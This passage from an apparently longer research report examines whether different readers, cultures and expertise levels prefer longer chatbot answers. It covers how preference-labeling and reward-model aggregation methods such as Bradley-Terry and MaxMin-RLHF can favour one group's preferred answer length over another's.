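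Wang and Wang's study of car mechanics, as described by Li, de Jong and Karreman, fits the theories better. Most of the Chinese mechanics searched the documentation from general information to specific, while the German mechanics often did the reverse. However, this finding concerns the order in which people look for information, not how much they want to read.

Xiao's master's thesis, *Cultural Differences and User Instructions* (2018), tested a manual based on the same minimalist principles as Carroll's. Twenty-four Chinese and 24 Western participants used it for eight tasks with an epilator, a hair-removal device. The Western participants rated the manual more usable and better at holding their attention. In interviews, though, the two groups had much the same opinions of its structure, writing style, visual design and information about errors. They differed only on whether the information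 should be in chronological order.

The ratings may mean that short manuals suit Westerners better, or that the Chinese participants were stricter raters. We can't tell, because nobody used a longer manual.

### Votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot companies and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of choices that people in many countries have made between answers. Each collection has a limitation that prevents a firm conclusion about whether some cultures prefer longer answers.

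In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare 21,690 pairs of answers, with three raters for each pair. The raters mildly preferred longer answers. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, an AI judge picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and the human raters favoured longer answers slightly more than the judge did. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

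The researchers pooled the ten languages for this analysis and had no raters from outside India, so it can't show whether Indians like long answers more than other people do. The questions were about health, money and local culture, not technical subjects. The raters also seemed to like answers that explained things with examples, which make an answer longer, so they may have been choosing the examples rather than the length.

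*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers far more of the world, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. But the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't distort people's choices. Answers with more characters still scored higher. The 44-word explanation of "mutable" would barely fit that limit, and the step-by-step explanation of the default list would be far too long. All the participants spoke English, most of the conversations were meant to be about values or controversies, and the analysis of length doesn't separate results by country.

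People can only express a preference between answers that differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, drew four answers from the same model in the usual way and found that they were often too alike for training on people's choices to teach a model the values that many of those people held. The same could be true of length, since people who prefer 50-word answers can't show it by voting if every answer is 300 words long.

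To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write several answers at once, each reflecting different values. They collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, often with the person's reasons. The paper analyses values. Somebody could also search the data for differences in preferred length between countries, but the method makes the answers differ in values, and not necessarily in length.

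The voting site LMArena has plenty of coding questions, but sorting its votes by language doesn't separate them by culture, because the English votes could come from Ohio, Lagos or Bangalore. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which uses the site's earlier name, 77% of its conversations up to January 2024 were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and less than 2% were in any other language. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines how length and formatting relate to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, but all of the conversations were in French.

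Another way to compare languages is to use the same questions in each. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) translated 20 English instructions into six other languages and had people choose between answers. They had only 15 annotators across the seven languages, so one person's habits could look like a national trait. Asked which answer sounded more human, the annotators declared a tie in 95.1% of the French comparisons and 2.5% of the Hindi ones. The annotators' different ideas of when to call a tie are a more likely explanation than a general difference between French and Indian people. The researchers also avoided questions that needed specialised knowledge.

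*Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing this question. Its survey asked whether people wanted detailed or concise answers for each of several purposes, including specialised problems such as coding. The Chinese version received 297 responses and the English version 114. But the English version also circulated on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and among international graduate students, and the survey didn't record anyone's profession, so even a large difference between the two versions could come from who filled them in. The questions were also about answers in general, not about particular ones, and people can choose a longer answer than the one they call ideal, as the Auckland students did.

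### Why a country's average says little about a person

Suppose a better study found that people in one country wanted longer answers than people in another, and that the averages differed by half a standard deviation, roughly the size of the benefit that beginners get from detailed support. If preferences in both countries followed a bell curve, a random person from the first country would want a longer answer than a random person from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ.

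The existing studies find a lot of variation within groups. In the Excel experiment, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how long they looked at the manual, but individual students' times ranged from 40 seconds to nearly 12 minutes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about values within every country. Among the American participants studied by Kirk and colleagues, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite of four.

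A large minority of users can also have the opposite preference to the average. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates individual users' preferences from the answers they chose. A user with average preferences would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users preferred the answer without the table.

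Length was an exception among the format and style features in that study because users' tastes varied by less than the average preference, so most people leaned the same way. If tastes follow a bell curve, fewer than one user in six leaned the other way. A single default length therefore seems more reasonable than a single rule about tables. But the estimate is for an average prompt, and someone who usually likes long answers may still want a short one when their code is broken.

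## Whether one labeler can judge for readers unlike themselves

Visitors to LMArena vote on answers to their own questions, but paid labelers usually judge answers to a stranger's question and may know far more about the subject than the stranger does. A labeler who gets the default-list question has to guess whether it comes from a first-year student or from an experienced programmer who is new to Python. There is fairly good evidence that knowledgeable people guess badly about beginners, but little of it comes from programming.

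### The labeler's instructions

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeling project at the chip company Nvidia and includes the labelers' instructions. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labeled 40,476 comparisons. The questions came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers.

For the 8,857 comparisons about code, labelers needed work experience in software engineering, which excluded beginners. About 25% of these labelers were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, so many of them probably grew up speaking a language other than English.

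Another 8,063 comparisons were in 13 languages other than English, and their labelers had to be fluent in the language. These labelers had to skip any question that required coding, while the coding labelers had to skip any question that was mostly not in English. Both groups would therefore have skipped a question in Spanish about the default list. Wang and colleagues list this gap among the limitations of their data.

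Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Then they recorded which answer they preferred and how strongly. Several of the instructions bear on the default-list question, and they pull in different directions:

| Instruction | Answer it seems to favour |
|---|---|
| The most helpful answers contain no unnecessary information | Two-line fix |
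| Generally prefer answers that add clarity through relevant explanation | Step-by-step explanation |
| Check that the code has enough comments to be readable | Commented code |
| If two answers are tied, slightly prefer the shorter one | Two-line fix |

The verbosity scale is meant to separate length from quality. It rates an answer's length relative to what the question called for, from 1 for the most concise answer possible to 5 for a particularly long one. This rating usually shouldn't affect the preference. An answer loses points for clarity if irrelevant details make it long, and for correctness if it is too short to include something important.

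This arrangement is sensible but only works if the labeler knows which details are irrelevant to the reader. A beginner needs to be told that Python works out the default value while running the `def` line, but an expert would consider that padding. A labeler who pictures the wrong reader will mark the answer down for a fault it doesn't have, and the mark will look like a judgement about clarity or correctness.

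Length also came up often in the labelers' written reasons. About 38% of the reasons for coding preferences contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough", compared with 31% for general questions, though some of these words may refer to depth rather than length. Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments explains the difference.

The rule about ties creates a different problem. A labeler who finds the two-line fix and the step-by-step explanation equally good has to choose the fix, so the label records a preference the labeler didn't have. The labelers probably saw few answers that short, though, because the coding answers averaged 2,101 characters and the two-line fix has about 60.

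### The reader in the labeler's mind

The instructions contain only a few hints about the reader. They tell labelers to penalise a highly technical answer if an "average adult" would find it very hard to understand and a much more accessible answer was possible. That works for a question about vaccines or mortgages, but the average adult doesn't program, so imagining one won't help a labeler decide whether the person asking about `items=[]` knows what an expression is.

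The labelers could also assume that users are fluent in English. An English answer to a Chinese question loses two points for clarity, while a Japanese answer loses four. This assumption disadvantages people who write in Chinese because they find English tiring, although the English answer still loses some points.

A labeler may learn little about the reader from the question itself. "Why is `'milk'` still in the list?" could come from almost anyone. Other questions contain more clues, and the coding labelers could also read any earlier part of the conversation. Someone who has just asked what a function is probably needs more than a two-line fix.

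Wang and colleagues also trained models to do the judging. They described the model in its prompt as an expert at scoring answers and asked it whether an answer has enough detail "without being too verbose". The prompt has no separate scale for length, no rule favouring the shorter answer in a tie, and no description of the reader. A human labeler and a model could therefore judge two answers equally good but produce opposite labels, because the human has to lean towards the shorter one and the model can pick either.

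### What agreement between labelers can hide

The HelpSteer3 labelers appear to have agreed extremely well. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and found 0.897 for code and 0.857 for the other languages. But the experts who rated Python snippets for Mokhova and colleagues disagreed a great deal.

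The difference in tasks is probably part of the explanation. Mokhova and colleagues used pairs of working snippets that differed in one respect. In HelpSteer3, two models answered each question, and some models were much weaker than others, so one answer must often have been plainly worse.

The researchers also removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. Three to five people scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores closest together. If even those were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something.

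If five labelers compared the two-line fix with the step-by-step explanation and gave scores of −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2, the researchers would keep the three 2s and count the pair as perfect agreement that the explanation is better. With only three labelers and scores of −2, 2 and 2, the researchers would discard the pair.

This filters out careless work well, but it also hides disagreement between labelers who have different readers in mind, such as when two are thinking of a busy professional and three of a student. All the coding labelers had worked in software, so even perfect agreement among them wouldn't show that beginners would agree too.

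Wang and colleagues show how a model answered one request before and after training on their English-language preferences. The request was for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters. The original model gave a tune and then explained the notation. The trained model explained the notation both before and after the tune. Someone who asks for ABC notation by name may well know how to read it.

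The trained model's lesson was also partly wrong, because it described an apostrophe as raising a note by a semitone instead of an octave. One example can't show that the training generally made answers longer or less accurate, but a labeler who doesn't read music could easily have preferred the lesson.

### Why knowing the answer gets in the way

In 1999 Hinds published an experiment on what she called the curse of expertise. Experts predicted how long beginners would take to do simple voicemail tasks on a cell phone. According to a blog post by OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the researchers tried to improve the predictions by asking experts to recall learning the skill themselves and by giving them a list of problems beginners commonly had, but neither helped.

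Thinking back may fail because the memory is wrong. Roy and Christenfeld's *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007) suggests that people underestimate how long a task will take because they remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. A programmer who remembers understanding default lists straight away may have spent an evening on them.

A series of experiments with trivia questions helps explain what goes wrong. In the first, reported in Tullis and Feder's (2023) *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, 131 students answered 40 questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying it. They did this three times with the same questions. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions, so the researchers knew the true percentages.

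As the participants learned the answers, their average estimate moved further from the truth, and they became less able to tell which questions other people would find hard. The second effect matters more for a labeler, who has to notice which sentence a beginner can't do without. Both effects were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but the participants had only just learned the answers, while a programmer may have known about default lists for ten years.

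Tullis and Feder found little support for the obvious explanation, that people rely too much on their own knowledge when they think about others. Their participants relied on their own experience less as they learned, and when the researchers reduced that reliance further, the estimates didn't improve.

They argue instead that learning removes a useful clue. If you struggle with a question, other people probably will too. Once you know all the answers, every question feels easy, so you can no longer use your own difficulty to judge which ones other people will find hard.

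Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies of people's tendency to judge what others know by what they know themselves. Warnings about this bias, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and rewards for ignoring one's own knowledge all failed to reduce it. If those studies are right, adding "imagine that the reader is a beginner" to a labeler's instructions won't achieve much. A labeler would need outside information about beginners, such as how many could fix `def log(message, seen={})` after reading each answer. OpenSesame similarly advises course designers to test their material on real students.

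Explaining a bug is very different from answering a trivia question, though. A programmer's question contains more clues about the reader than a list of trivia does, and some experts see beginners make mistakes every day. But experience of judging doesn't always help. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found evidence that expertise can make people less accurate when they judge novices' performances, as competition judges often do. Those judges were assessing the novices themselves, however, while a labeler assesses an answer written for novices.

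### Experts' explanations can teach beginners more

People who misjudge beginners can still explain things well to them. In *Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, Lachner and Nückles (2013) gave 68 university students, most in their first year of medicine or biology, a short explanation of an infection of the heart valves. Some students got one by a cardiologist with at least 15 years' experience, and the others got one by a fifth-year medical student.

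The cardiologists' explanations had fewer details than the medical students' but connected them better. In a typical pair, the cardiologist used 24 concepts and linked them all, while the medical student used 52 and left them in eight separate clusters.

| | Fifth-year student's explanation | Cardiologist's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test of facts (out of 9) | 4.18 | 4.76 |
| Test of transfer (out of 9) | 3.63 | 5.44 |
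| Share of comments that only restated the text | 51% | 33% |
| Share of comments that linked the text to what the reader knew | 11% | 20% |
| Share of comments that expressed confusion | 16% | 22% |

The difference on the test of facts could be due to chance, but the difference on the transfer test was large, about one standard deviation. The last three rows come from recordings of the students thinking aloud as they read. Students who read a cardiologist's explanation did more to make sense of it.

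They may also have been slightly more confused, though that difference could also be due to chance. The explanation that taught more didn't feel clearly easier. Each student read only one explanation, so the experiment can't show which they would have chosen, but a beginner acting as labeler might well have picked the medical student's.

The benefit is almost certainly exaggerated, because the researchers used only four explanations and deliberately chose the two best-connected ones by experts and the two most fragmented ones by students. Their earlier study had found that the experts' advantage came from good connections and that leaving out details made no difference. The result therefore supports making answers more coherent but doesn't show that they should be shorter.

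Lachner and Nückles also describe a 2001 study of electrical engineering by Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer in which each kind of explanation had its own advantage. Beginners who learned from less advanced explainers did better on problems close to the ones they had studied, and beginners who learned from experts did better on problems further away. For the default list, a close problem would be the same fault with a dictionary. A more distant one would be this function:

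```python
def log(message, when=datetime.now()):
    print(when, message)
```

A function that prints a default argument of `datetime.now()` prints the same time at every call, because Python works out the default once, when it runs the `def` line. Someone who knows this might see the problem, but a reader who has learned only that lists make bad defaults won't, since the code has no list in it.

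*Inquiry-Based Mathematics Education* (Evans and Dietrich, 2022), a review of teaching methods, describes a similar result. Schoolteachers mostly explained a problem by listing the steps of the solution, while mathematicians, who knew less about teaching, also explained why the steps were necessary. High-school students who read explanations with reasons were better at applying the method than those who read only the steps. A labeler who wants to help beginners should therefore look for reasons as well as steps.

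All these experts were writing explanations, which is a different task from choosing between two written by someone else. An expert might write a coherent explanation out of habit and still choose a fragmented one because it has more detail.

### Teachers choosing for beginners

Teachers choose explanations for beginners as part of their job, and they later see how well those explanations worked. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) asked 44 Java teachers to rank hints for students who were stuck. The researchers collected 25 hints for each piece of real student code, 20 from AI models and five from experienced teachers. At least eight of the judges compared each set without knowing who or what had written the hints.

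Length and reading level mattered most. Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked best, as did hints written at or below an American ninth-grade reading level (about age 14). Hints that offered alternative ways to solve the problem ranked worse, and emotional tone made no difference. GPT-4, with a carefully designed prompt, wrote better hints than the human experts did.

The step-by-step explanation of the default list has about 110 words, which is within the preferred range of 80 to 160, and the two-line fix is far below it. But that range is for hints, which are supposed to help students find the solution themselves. It may not apply to these answers, because both give the solution away.

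More importantly, teachers chose this range. Students didn't rank the hints in the study, so the result doesn't show whether beginners would have made the same choices. There is some evidence that they might not have. Novices in the error-message experiment by Moraru and colleagues tended to prefer the short messages, which were far below 80 words. Brown and colleagues cite a study by MacNeil and colleagues in which students preferred concise, high-level explanations of code to line-by-line ones. Neither study used hints like these, so the comparison is loose.

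Teachers and students may also want different things from the same hint. Brown and colleagues describe interviews in which secondary school teachers preferred explanations that guide students over ones that simply tell them what is wrong. That preference is reasonable for someone who will keep teaching the student, but the student may just want the program to run. If the label is meant to record what teaches best, the teacher could be the better judge, but recording what beginners want requires asking them.

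Teachers also differ in their judgments. In another study that Brown and colleagues cite, experts disagreed about when to step in and help a student, and sometimes one expert's reason for stepping in was another's reason for holding back. Such differences may average out across a few dozen teachers, but if one teacher does all the labeling, the labels will reflect that teacher's particular views.

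### Asking a model to play the beginner

Beginners are easy enough to recruit, but a company that wants novices, experts and speakers of thirty languages to judge every answer would need many people. Prompting a language model to play each of them would be much cheaper.

Wang and colleagues considered having models act as specialist labelers. In 2025 they knew of no evidence on how well such models' preferences compared with those of human specialists. They noted that leading AI companies were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest models. They also noted that GPT-4, which some earlier projects had used as a labeler, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

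Playing a novice may be harder for a model than playing a specialist, because it has to set aside information it already has, such as why `'milk'` is still in the list. If Tullis and Feder are right about people, the hard part is predicting which parts of the explanation would confuse a beginner, and an instruction to act like one doesn't identify those parts. A model might do this better than a person, since it has presumably been trained on many questions that real beginners asked online, but that needs to be tested.

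The usual tests of AI judges don't measure how well a judge can stand in for a different kind of reader. RewardBench, for example, measures how often a judge picks the answer that the benchmark treats as better, and GPT-4 scored 86% on it. A good imitation of a beginner should score lower than an expert on such a test, because real beginners sometimes choose a wrong answer that looks thorough.

The models told to rewrite descriptions in beginner's English almost never succeeded, which is a reason for caution. But they were older models, and nobody asked them to choose the answer another reader would prefer.

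A proper test would compare a model's choices with those of real people. Suppose 100 beginners choose between the two-line fix and the step-by-step explanation, and 60 choose the explanation. The researchers would then ask the model to make the same choice many times in the role of a beginner and many times with no role. If both sets of choices are equally close to the beginners' choices, the role has not helped the model match the beginners.

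If the model playing a beginner picks the explanation every time, it matches the majority but fails to represent the other 40 people. It would also need to judge correctly how strong the preference is on other questions, where beginners may favour the shorter answer.

A model could also seem convincing by acting out a stereotype. If it were told to act as a non-native speaker, it might always choose the simplest English, even though most non-native speakers in Guo's survey said they read English well.

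## How a mixed set of choices becomes one default answer

A company that recruits real novices alongside its experts doesn't need anyone to imagine what a beginner would want. But the two groups' choices will sometimes conflict, and developers still have to turn them into one default answer. The standard method ignores who made each choice, so the default can depend on the ratio of novices to experts among the labelers. This effect is well established mathematically, but there is much less evidence about its size in commercial chatbots, because most experiments use small models and simulated people.

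### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. For a long answer L and a short answer S:

$$P(L \text{ beats } S) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_L-r_S)}}$$

L wins half the time when the rewards are equal, 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

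Developers use the formula in reverse, because they know the choices and need the rewards. If a share P of the choices went to L, the gap that fits best is:

$$r_L - r_S = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The reward model receives the question and the answers but not the labeler's identity, so P is the share across all labelers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each group then counts in proportion to its share of the labels.

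In an invented example, novices choose the step-by-step explanation of the default list over the two-line fix 80% of the time, and experts choose it 30% of the time. If 20% of the labelers are novices, P is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. The reward gap is −0.41, so the two-line fix gets the higher reward. If 64% are novices, P is 0.62 and the gap is +0.49, so the explanation gets the higher reward, although neither group's preferences have changed. The two answers get equal rewards when 40% of the labelers are novices.

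### From a majority to almost every answer

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the chatbot would learn to give the winning answer every time, even if it had won by only 51% to 49%, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

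With the penalty, training multiplies the starting odds of a long answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and a 62% majority prefers the long one, which makes the gap 0.49. At β = 1, the chatbot gives the long answer 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 4.9, the odds are about 134 to 1, and the chatbot gives the long answer about 99% of the time.

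| Novices among the labelers | Choices for the long answer | Reward gap | Long answers after training (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 35% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 52.5% | +0.10 | 73% |
| 64% | 62% | +0.49 | 99% |

Real training is more complicated than this example. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting versions of two small models often strongly favoured one of two answers, perhaps because the answers differed in length. If the starting model gave 99 short answers for every long one, the same 62% majority would raise the share of long answers to only 57%. Developers may also stop training early.

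The calculation also leaves out the users. If 64% of a chatbot's users are novices but only 20% of its labelers are, it will give the short answer 98% of the time, even though most of its users would choose the long one. Nvidia's coding labelers all needed experience working in software, so such a gap is quite possible. Developers who know which labelers are novices can correct for it by counting each novice's label 3.2 times and each expert's 0.45 times, which brings P back to 0.62.

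Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the chatbot's answers match the labelers' split, 62% long and 38% short. This makes sense for a question like "Please suggest a drink", but it works badly for technical help, because the chatbot would pick a length at random, regardless of the reader. If each user always prefers the same length, always giving the long answer would suit 62% of users, while the random mixture would suit 53% (0.62² + 0.38²).

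### What a single labeler does

The mix of labelers matters much less when novices and experts prefer the same answer to different degrees. Suppose novices choose the long answer 90% of the time and experts 60%. Any mix of the two groups gives the long answer between 60% and 90% of the choices, which is always a majority. The ratings of comment styles followed this pattern, with block comments ahead in both groups.

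If one person did all the labeling, the default in the crossing example would depend on whether the company hired a typical novice or a typical expert. In the example where the two groups differ only in degree, the default would be the same either way.

But the labeler may not be typical. If 60% of experts prefer the long answer, a company that hires one expert has a 40% chance of getting someone who prefers the short one. If it hired 101 experts, the majority would favour the long answer about 98% of the time.

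Hiring more experts doesn't help with a crossing difference, though. If only 30% of experts prefer the long answer, a majority of 101 experts will almost certainly choose the short one, just as a typical expert would.

A single labeler's taste could also become entrenched. Once a chatbot has learned to give short answers, labelers in the next round may have no long ones to choose. Novices who find the short answers useless may stop using the chatbot, which would remove their votes from the data. I know of no study that has followed a coding assistant through several rounds to see whether this happens.

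### What the label leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeler was and what they were looking for.

The label also doesn't record how much people lose when they get the other answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That helps the majority slightly, but it could stop poorer students from finding out how to afford college.

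The default-list question could have the same problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 users are novices, and preferences are as in the crossing example. The short answer wins the vote because 60 users prefer it. Suppose each of those 60 would spend 20 seconds skimming the long answer, while each of the 16 novices who prefer the long answer would stay stuck for ten minutes if they got the short one. The short answer would then waste 160 minutes in total, eight times as much as the 20 minutes wasted by the long one.

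Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons between answers can't show which one has the highest average value to people.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much harm this can do. They imagine a small minority who value one answer highly and a majority who very slightly prefer all the others. Because the majority choose almost at random, the researchers can choose a minority size at which every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. Nobody could then tell from the results which answer the minority values highly.

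The loss depends on how reliably people choose what they value. Suppose someone who gets full value from one answer and none from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. By Gölz and colleagues' formula, if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value. Standard training can guarantee less, and the penalty for drifting can make its worst case much worse. These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they don't show how much value real chatbots lose.

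Developers could collect more information instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the types of labeler, under certain mathematical conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a clue to how strongly they feel. That may be hard to apply to explanations of code, where a labeler could be slow simply because one answer takes longer to read.

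### When a middle answer wins

Labelers often compare more than two answers to a question. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose a middle answer to the default-list question contains the two-line fix and one sentence saying that Python makes the default list only once. Of 100 labelers, 40 rank the answers long, middle, short, and 40 rank them short, middle, long. The other 20 put the middle answer first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second. The middle answer is the first choice of the fewest people, but it wins because it beats each of the others 60 to 40, giving it a Borda count of 60%, compared with 45% each for the long and short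 answers.

The middle answer is a good result if it gives both groups most of what they want. An expert can copy the two lines and stop reading, and a novice gets the missing fact. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about the worst-off users would choose the first.

A compromise answer can also be worse for everybody. If a developer cut the step-by-step explanation in half, it would still be too long for the expert, and the novice would never reach the repair in step 5. A good compromise depends on the answer's content and order as well as its length.

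The winner can also depend on which other answers the labelers see. Suppose 52 labelers rank the answers long, middle, short, and 48 rank them middle, short, long. If they compare only the long and middle answers, the long one wins by 52 to 48. But if they also compare both with the short answer, the middle one wins, with a Borda count of 74% against 52% for the long one, because everyone prefers the middle answer to the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which adding slightly reworded versions of one answer can change the rewards of the others.

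Real reward models can also go wrong because they use the same internal settings to score every answer to every question. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can give the lower score to the answer that every labeler prefers.

### Protecting the smaller group

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on labels from people who had been instructed to choose either the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. The model's training data didn't include which instruction each labeler had followed.

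When one version of the method was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, it attributed 89% of the variation in rewards to the answers themselves. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and only 53% for both sets together, a sign that the combined labels mixed two standards. A wide range of predicted rewards for the step-by-step explanation could similarly warn a developer that labelers disagree about it, but it wouldn't show whether they disagree because some are novices and others experts or because some labeled carelessly.

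Chakraborty and colleagues go further and try to serve both groups. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts labelers into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At each step of the chatbot's training, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward. Sorting the labelers requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

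The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small model, to continue film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the choices favoured more positive text and 20% favoured shorter text. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive text but not to keep it short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its text was both positive and short.

The same text could please both groups because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about positivity. It would be harder to please both novices and experts if they wanted opposite lengths.

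A second experiment involved a direct conflict. GPT-4 played users who wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and users who wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the sizes of the two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
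|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The minority lost most of its accuracy as soon as the other group was twice its size, as you would expect if the larger group determines the default answer.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model. The chatbot trained on the 10-to-1 mix won 55% of comparisons by the elementary-school standard and 45% by the PhD standard, which was apparently the minority's. The one trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%. In a similar test, some users wanted concise answers and others wanted very informative ones. The chatbot trained on the 10-to-1 mix won 54% by the concise standard and 46% by the informative one, while the MaxMin-RLHF chatbot won 54.5% and 56%. There were only 50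 test questions, so several of these gaps could be due to chance.

The max-min rule can also have odd results. In the crossing example, the long answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the short one's for novices, while the short answer's is 0.85 higher for experts. If each group's less preferred answer counted as zero and there were no penalty for drifting, the rule would give long answers 38% of the time, whether novices were 5% or 95% of the labelers. Experts care less about getting their favourite, so they would need to get it more often to reach the same expected reward as novices. The rule might avoid this if it could choose an answer that both groups liked fairly well.

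Later methods also assume several groups but combine them differently. *MPO* (2025) trains models for different preferences and then mixes them, partly because of what it calls practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the labels as coming from a mixture of hidden groups, whose weights depend on the context.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares a single reward model with separate reward models for predicting preferences in answer style. The study simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise answers (20–35 words), detailed answers (60–90 words) or technical answers (40–60 words). The single model predicted 46.9% of the raters' choices correctly, and the separate models predicted 67.9%. Using separate models also reduced the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served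 groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

This is weak evidence about real users. The single model did worse than guessing, so it was a poor baseline. The researchers call one group the majority, although they made all three groups the same size.

### The case for one default

One default is fine when the groups rank the answers in the same order, and it can be fine even when individuals disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices rank answers by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but a preference about length doesn't, because someone who values the long answer more than average will probably value the short one less. The pooled ranking can still be right in that case, but the proof no longer guarantees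 it.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against a single default because its mismatches with a user's preferences add up. A user with minority preferences in formality, detail and style gets an answer that is wrong for them in all three ways. A chatbot could avoid this by adapting to each user, but it would have to judge the user correctly.

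A simpler reply is that users can ask for more. In the example with 100 users, the short default lost them 160 minutes in total because 16 novices stayed stuck. If all 16 asked "why?" and got the explanation 30 seconds later, the loss would be only eight minutes, compared with 20 for the long default. But if two of them didn't think to ask, the loss would rise to 27 minutes, and the long default would be better.

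## Fitting the answer to the reader, and where that fails

A user who asks "why?" is already fitting the answer to themselves, one question at a time. Developers have several ways of making this easier or unnecessary. For the default-list question, they would work like this:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a level or length | "I'm new to Python" or "code only" | An answer to suit | The user doesn't think to say, or misjudges their level |
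| The system infers the level | The question's wording, the user's typing or earlier chats | An answer for the inferred level | The inference is wrong |
| The reader adjusts the answer | A slider or a "simpler" button | Another version of the answer | The versions barely differ |
| Training uses labels with extra information | Each labeler's group, or each answer's length | A model that can give different readers different answers | The chatbot doesn't know which reader it has |

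### Saying what you want

Companies have built settings for the most common requests. Anthropic added ready-made styles to Claude in November 2024, including a concise one and an explanatory one. In summer 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that takes students through a problem with questions and hints. When it released GPT-5 that August, it let developers set the model's verbosity to low, medium or high. Companies often rename or replace such settings.

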